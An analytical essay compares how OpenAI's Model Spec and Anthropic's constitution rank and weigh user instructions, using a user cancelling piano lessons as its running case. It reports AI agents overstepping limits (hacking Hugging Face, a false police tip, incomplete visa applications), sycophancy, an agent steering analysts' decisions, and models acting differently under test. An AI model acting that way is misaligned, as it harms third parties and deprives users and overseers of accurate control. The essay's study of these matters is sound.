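OpenAI published the newest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it puts faithfulness to human intent first, followed by minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. These values can conflict. For example, when Mara tells her assistant to cancel her piano lessons, faithfulness to her intent and care for her may seem to require different actions.

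### The chain of command

An assistant often takes instructions from several parties at once. Suppose Mara uses an assistant that a small software company built on one of OpenAI's models. OpenAI, the software company and Mara can all give the model instructions, and OpenAI's Model Spec ranks those instructions in a chain of command.

The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) sets out the levels in detail. Root rules come from the Spec itself, and nobody can override them. They are mostly prohibitions, such as those against contributing to catastrophic risks. OpenAI also sets system rules, which it can vary by product or by the user's age. The instructions of developers, such as the software company, rank next, followed by the user's. Guidelines rank last and cover matters like tone. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts line by line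 and calls the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

To decide what to do, the model collects every instruction that might apply. It drops any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, any that a later message at the same level has replaced, and any that seem mistaken. It then tries to follow the rest.

Under this ranking, a higher instruction prevails without being weighed against a lower one. If the software company has told the model not to send messages after ten at night, and Mara tells it to send a cancellation at eleven, the company's rule prevails even if the message matters far more to her than the hour does to the company. The rule excludes her instruction before its importance is considered, much as Colin's promise excluded his book from the decision about his son's school.

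The chain of command has no level for Mara's own good, so her good can override her instruction only if someone with higher authority has made a rule to that effect. OpenAI has made some rules of this kind. For example, it says a model shouldn't provide instructions for self-harm. But nobody has made one about piano lessons, so under the chain of command Mara's instruction still applies.

Mara has less protection from the software company. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude, on the theory that those who restrict their users too much will lose customers. The software company could therefore tell its assistant to wait a day before cancelling anything, for users' own good, and the model would normally comply. Mara could complain that the delay is paternalistic, but she would be objecting to the company's rule, which the model would only be applying.

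The lowest levels differ in how a user can change them. A user can override a guideline implicitly, through context or past behaviour, but can change a user-level default only with an explicit instruction. Asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, overrides a guideline by implicitly permitting swearing. So the model can treat what it knows about Mara as enough evidence to change its tone, but not to change a user-level default.

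OpenAI used to have a root rule that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions. In 2026 it moved the rule to the user level, so Mara can now tell her assistant not to bother her about cancellation fees. But the assistant shouldn't conclude from her impatience that she doesn't care about them. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although it may make little practical difference.

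### The same words from different sources

Mara's assistant could see the sentence "cancel all future lessons" in a message she types to it, in an email from her teacher, or in a message she wrote to a friend a year ago, which it finds while searching her mail. Under the Spec, the sentence is an instruction to the assistant only when she types it to the assistant. Quoted text, images and tool outputs have no authority by default, so the assistant should treat any instructions in them as information.

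This rule is mainly for security, because a stranger can hide commands in a web page or an email and hope that an assistant will carry them out. Anthropic's constitution has a similar rule. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account rather than simply follow them.

The rule closely matches Groll's contrast between orders and testimony. If the teacher writes "cancel Wednesday, I have flu", his email is good evidence that there will be no lesson, but only until the assistant learns he sent it last winter.

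Even Mara's own words don't count as instructions when the assistant reads them through a tool. Her emails calling the piano the best part of her week are evidence about her, as is any email in which she threatened to quit. She can also authorize the assistant to follow someone else's instructions. If she tells it to follow her teacher's instructions about rescheduling, it can move a lesson when he emails to ask.

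The assistant can't give itself authority, either. Its earlier messages have the same authority as tool outputs, so if it wrote on Monday that Mara would always want to play, that sentence isn't an instruction on Wednesday.

This still doesn't settle the dispute between the command view and the evidence view. An assistant can recognize that only Mara may give orders about her lessons and still weigh her order against everything it has read. To rule that out, a developer has to say what the assistant may do with its estimate of her preferences.

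### Letter, spirit and prediction

Parts of the new Spec sound like the evidence view. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models must understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret their specific instructions. OpenAI wants its models to follow the letter and the spirit of an instruction. They should ask when they need to, and check when they expect that someone might not endorse their own request on reflection.

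However, OpenAI limits what a model may do with such expectations. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it warns that following instructions only literally will fail in cases people didn't anticipate, but that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment and risks paternalism. The model may consider how a user would respond to more information or time, and may help her think, but it may not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as one she has already made.

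In OpenAI's example, the model can warn a user that she might regret sending an angry email. Similarly, Mara's assistant may use its estimate of her idealized preferences to decide whether to mention the wedding, but not whether to cancel. Mowshowitz summarizes the policy as warning people when they are being foolish and then letting them go ahead.

He also complains that many of the new examples don't teach a model what to do in hard cases, because too many considerations support the same answer. The angry email is one such example, since most people would be glad of the warning and the rest could still send the email.

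Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has asked ChatGPT to stop him ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate fondant. The model should ask once whether he wants to make an exception, and place the order if he says yes. If he is ordering cupcakes for his child's class, it shouldn't ask.

On the evidence view, this user has told the model in advance that such orders are poor evidence of what he wants. His "yes" to the model's question comes from the same craving, so it adds little evidence. OpenAI still wants the model to place the order, as the command view requires. One could object that the model drops his earlier instruction too easily, since he gave it for moments like this. The question at least makes him decide whether to set that instruction aside. But a dessert is a small matter, and the example doesn't show what the model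 should do for someone who asked it to keep him from gambling.

The 2025 rule about instructions that a model suspects are mistaken could let the model discard any order it disagreed with, if "mistaken" meant "bad for the user". The rule makes more sense if "mistaken" refers to slips, such as saying Tuesday when the lesson is on Wednesday. The 2026 instruction to check with the user also suggests this reading, because a model that could simply drop the order would have no need to check.

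### Gaps and limits

An assistant has to make many choices that its user never mentioned. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* expects models that act for people to fill in details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. The 2025 version illustrates a misunderstanding with a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all his files. The assistant could have followed the instruction more cautiously without any theory of what would be good for the user.

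OpenAI wants users to be able to see when a model fills a gap using what it knows about them. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a user comparing job offers. The model may use a priority she mentioned before, such as predictable hours, but it must tell her about the assumption so she can correct it if she now cares more about salary.

OpenAI goes further on style. It removed most of its detailed instructions about how models should write, because it thinks a user's feedback and context are evidence of what she likes. Slanted answers are an exception. Infobae reports that a user can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it guesses she would like to hear it. In Clubic's example, a user who has described himself as a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. He should get both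 sides' arguments unless he asks for a partisan account. Requiring an explicit request seems sensible here, since people are less likely to notice a missing argument than an overlong paragraph.

The new Spec most clearly rules out using inference to extend what someone has authorized. In another of Clubic's examples, ChatGPT is asked to book a business trip to London. It must first propose definite limits, including a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, and then stay within them even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests. If a hotel that would put the trip $100 over budget is far better for the traveller, the model has a reason to ask him about it but can't book it without his approval.

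A vague instruction also doesn't give the model unlimited authority. If a traveller tells ChatGPT to do whatever it takes to get a $150 change fee cancelled, and the airline's customer service says it makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers, the model can't invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether he will pay. This limit protects the airline from a lie and has nothing to do with the traveller's own good.

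Limits on what an assistant may do only partly protect Mara. An assistant can keep her lessons going just by not sending a message, so it doesn't exceed its authority by spending or sending anything. To protect her from that, OpenAI has to rely on the general duty to follow instructions and on the rule against treating predictions as decisions.

The Spec also treats some users as less entitled to decide. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. An age limit is a crude measure of competence, since some sixteen-year-olds have better judgment than some adults. But a user can easily tell which side of the limit she is on, whereas Mara couldn't tell which side of the Bayesian assistant's threshold she was on.

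### Claude's constitution

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's principles and rules of action. Anthropic prefers to explain what it cares about and rely on Claude's judgment, but it also sets some fixed limits.

Under its account of helpfulness, Claude should give people what they ask for, without reading their words too literally or too liberally. Claude should also attend to the goals behind a request and to standards the user hasn't stated. For example, a programmer who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work, but probably doesn't want Claude to rewrite it in another language. Claude should also respect users' right to make decisions within their own life and purview, and care about their long-term wellbeing.

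Anthropic asks Claude to balance these considerations, which seems like the compromise of giving some weight to Mara's wish to be obeyed. Her instruction and her right to decide favor cancelling the lessons, while her deeper goals and perhaps her wellbeing favor keeping them. An assistant that only balanced these considerations could decide either way.

But the constitution's example of respecting autonomy involves little balancing. If a user asks Claude to fix a bug in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. Anthropic doesn't make this depend on how much worse the user's method is. Mara's order is similar because the matter is her own and she has heard the objection, so Claude should presumably cancel.

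In other cases, the user's decision has weight but doesn't exclude her welfare from consideration. If she wants help with a legal activity that is dangerous only to herself, Anthropic tells Claude to weigh her welfare against her autonomy, and generally to err on the side of autonomy. Perhaps Claude should set her welfare aside in everyday decisions and weigh it only when the danger is serious, as the case of Tom suggested. The constitution doesn't say where the boundary between the two lies, and van Oosterum couldn't find it either.

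Anthropic's reasons are also harder to classify than its instructions. It distinguishes helpfulness from naive instruction-following and from pleasing the user, and wants Claude to help out of care for people. It is cautious about training a model to value only conformity to someone's directives, because such a model might have no other ethical basis for its behaviour if it ever rejected them. Training a model to be obedient and indifferent might also affect its character in unintended ways.

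The command view allows for a model that obeys people because it cares about them, rather than because it values obedience for its own sake. Bob's doctor could obey him because she cares about him and recognizes that the decision is his. Defenders of the view worry instead about a model that treats his right to decide as just one part of his welfare. Anthropic's wording is compatible with both kinds of model. It describes a right to make decisions, which suggests authority, but it also lists that right beside wellbeing among things to balance, as if it were one consideration to weigh against others.

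Anthropic does set some rules that Claude isn't supposed to weigh against anything, because it wants to leave no doubt about them. These are the constitution's hard constraints, such as never helping to create weapons that could cause mass casualties. Anthropic also asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight of AI, and this priority isn't meant to depend on Claude's other reasoning. OpenAI similarly tells its models to support oversight, correction and shutdown. Both companies give the people who supervise a model firmer guarantees than they give a user making a personal choice, such as giving up the piano.

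There is a case for this difference. A model that resists correction could harm far more people than one that is too slow to cancel lessons, which mostly harms a single user. A firm rule that users decide about their own lives would also cover some users in crisis, not only users like Mara. But the same argument would support a rule limited to ordinary, reversible decisions, and neither company seems to have written one.

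### What assistants do

These rules don't guarantee how assistants will behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its current models don't fully reflect the new Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), which describes itself as the first systematic audit of models against their own providers' published rules, starts from the same mismatch between rules and behavior. An April 2025 update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's specification. OpenAI attributed this to weighting feedback signals wrongly in training.

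Sycophancy can easily look like obedience. A sycophantic assistant would cancel Mara's lessons at once and praise her for a brave decision. But it would be responding to signs of her approval, not to her decision or her good, so it might just as readily try to talk her out of quitting if she seemed to want that.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's own tests of how well models follow the Spec, which covers conflicting instructions as well as matters like honesty and style. These tests can detect a model that ignores its user, but they are less suited to showing why a model complied.

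The most serious failures of 2026 affected organizations outside the AI companies. CNA connects the Spec's revision to OpenAI's disclosure that, during testing, one of its autonomous agents had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* reports that Anthropic disclosed that Claude had sent police a false tip about an unsolved murder during an internal test. Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department website.

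The agents in these incidents did things that nobody had authorized, but it would be a stretch to call this paternalism, since nobody reports that they were overruling someone for that person's own good. The incidents are still relevant to whether assistants should decide when to depart from an instruction. If a model doesn't reliably stay within limits, its developers have less reason to trust it to judge when an exception applies.

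### When the assistant shapes the instruction

An assistant may also get the outcome it prefers without disobeying anyone. The Insider describes an experiment that Anthropic's researchers published on 27 October 2026. They asked 50 professional analysts to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand a programme of advice for farmers. The analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and had to make four choices, each between two defensible options. For example, they could measure productivity as harvest per hectare or per unit of cost.

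For each choice, the researchers secretly tossed a coin to decide which option the agent would favour. They didn't allow the agent to mislead the analysts. The analysts chose the option it favoured 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if it had no influence. When an analyst had already stated a view and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time. Later, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, sometimes word for word, but only 15% mentioned where the arguments came from.

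The researchers had deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, so ordinary assistants may push less for theirs. Both options were reasonable, and an analyst may not care much about how to measure a harvest. Mara has two years of experience with the piano and would probably be harder to persuade. The analysts who worked with the agent were faster and made fewer serious errors, so they had good reason to listen to it.

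Even so, the experiment raises a problem for the command view, which allows the assistant to give advice. Suppose the assistant wants Mara to keep playing and truthfully reminds her about the wedding, and she says "all right, leave it". A log would show perfect obedience. She may have remembered something important, or the assistant may have largely decided for her, as Tsai feared could happen when someone offers reasons. If Mara is like the analysts, asking her afterwards wouldn't settle which happened, because she might sincerely describe the assistant's reasons as her own.

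The evidence view has a related problem when the assistant's advice has changed her instruction, because the new instruction is then weaker evidence of what she wanted before they talked. An assistant that ignored this would grow more confident by counting its own opinion, repeated back to it, as new evidence.

### Testing whether an instruction was obeyed or weighed

Most tests of assistants record only what the assistant did, so they can rarely distinguish an assistant that obeys Mara's order from one that weighs it as evidence. Researchers can tell the two apart with a carefully designed test that keeps her order fixed and changes the evidence about what is good for her.

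Researchers could write several versions of Mara's mailbox. In one, she often complains about the piano. In others, she praises it more and more and gets more upset about the times she nearly quit. In every version, she gives the same clear order, hears one reminder, and confirms. They would then count how often the assistant cancels.

The earlier Bayesian assistant shows why they need strong evidence as well as weak. With the same assumptions about how reliable her orders are, and if her confirmation adds nothing, it behaves as follows:

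| Probability, before the order, that she would keep the lessons | Probability, after the order, that she would cancel on reflection | Assistant that weighs the order | Assistant that obeys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.82 | Cancels | Cancels |
| 0.70 | 0.66 | Cancels | Cancels |
| 0.80 | 0.53 | Cancels | Cancels |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | Keeps the lessons | Cancels |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | Keeps the lessons | Cancels |

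Researchers who used only the first three mailboxes would see complete obedience from both. Real models also vary from one run to the next, so researchers would need about 140 runs with each mailbox to detect a fall in compliance from 95% to 85% by the usual statistical standards.

The evidence must concern only what is good for Mara. If the assistant also learned from the extra emails that the teacher needs her fees to pay his rent, it might hesitate for his sake even if it were obedient. The order must also be unambiguous, because the command view allows the assistant to use the extra emails to interpret an unclear one. A cancellation sent three days late should count as a failure to obey.

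If compliance falls as the evidence grows stronger, the assistant is weighing the order against that evidence. Steady compliance is harder to interpret, because the assistant may either treat the order as settling the matter or give obedience too much weight for something as minor as piano lessons to change the result. Raising the stakes would help distinguish these explanations, but very high stakes introduce the concerns about competence and rescue that make Tom's case so difficult. Some models may also recognize a test and behave differently. OpenAI's new Spec partly addresses this with a root rule that a model should treat side effects as real even when a task looks like an evaluation.

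Reading a model's reasoning could help, but Mara usually can't. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning from users, though it may show them a summary. A model's explanation of why it complied may also be inaccurate, just as the analysts' explanations of their own choices were incomplete.

Researchers could also keep the evidence the same and remove the instruction. In one version, Mara tells the assistant to cancel her piano lessons. In another, the assistant finds a private note in which she wrote, just as firmly and on the same evening, that she is finished with the piano. If the instruction and the note give the assistant the same information about what she wants, an assistant that only weighs evidence should cancel in both cases or in neither. An assistant that treats her instructions as commands should cancel when she tells it to, but should leave the lessons alone or ask her when it has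 only found the note.
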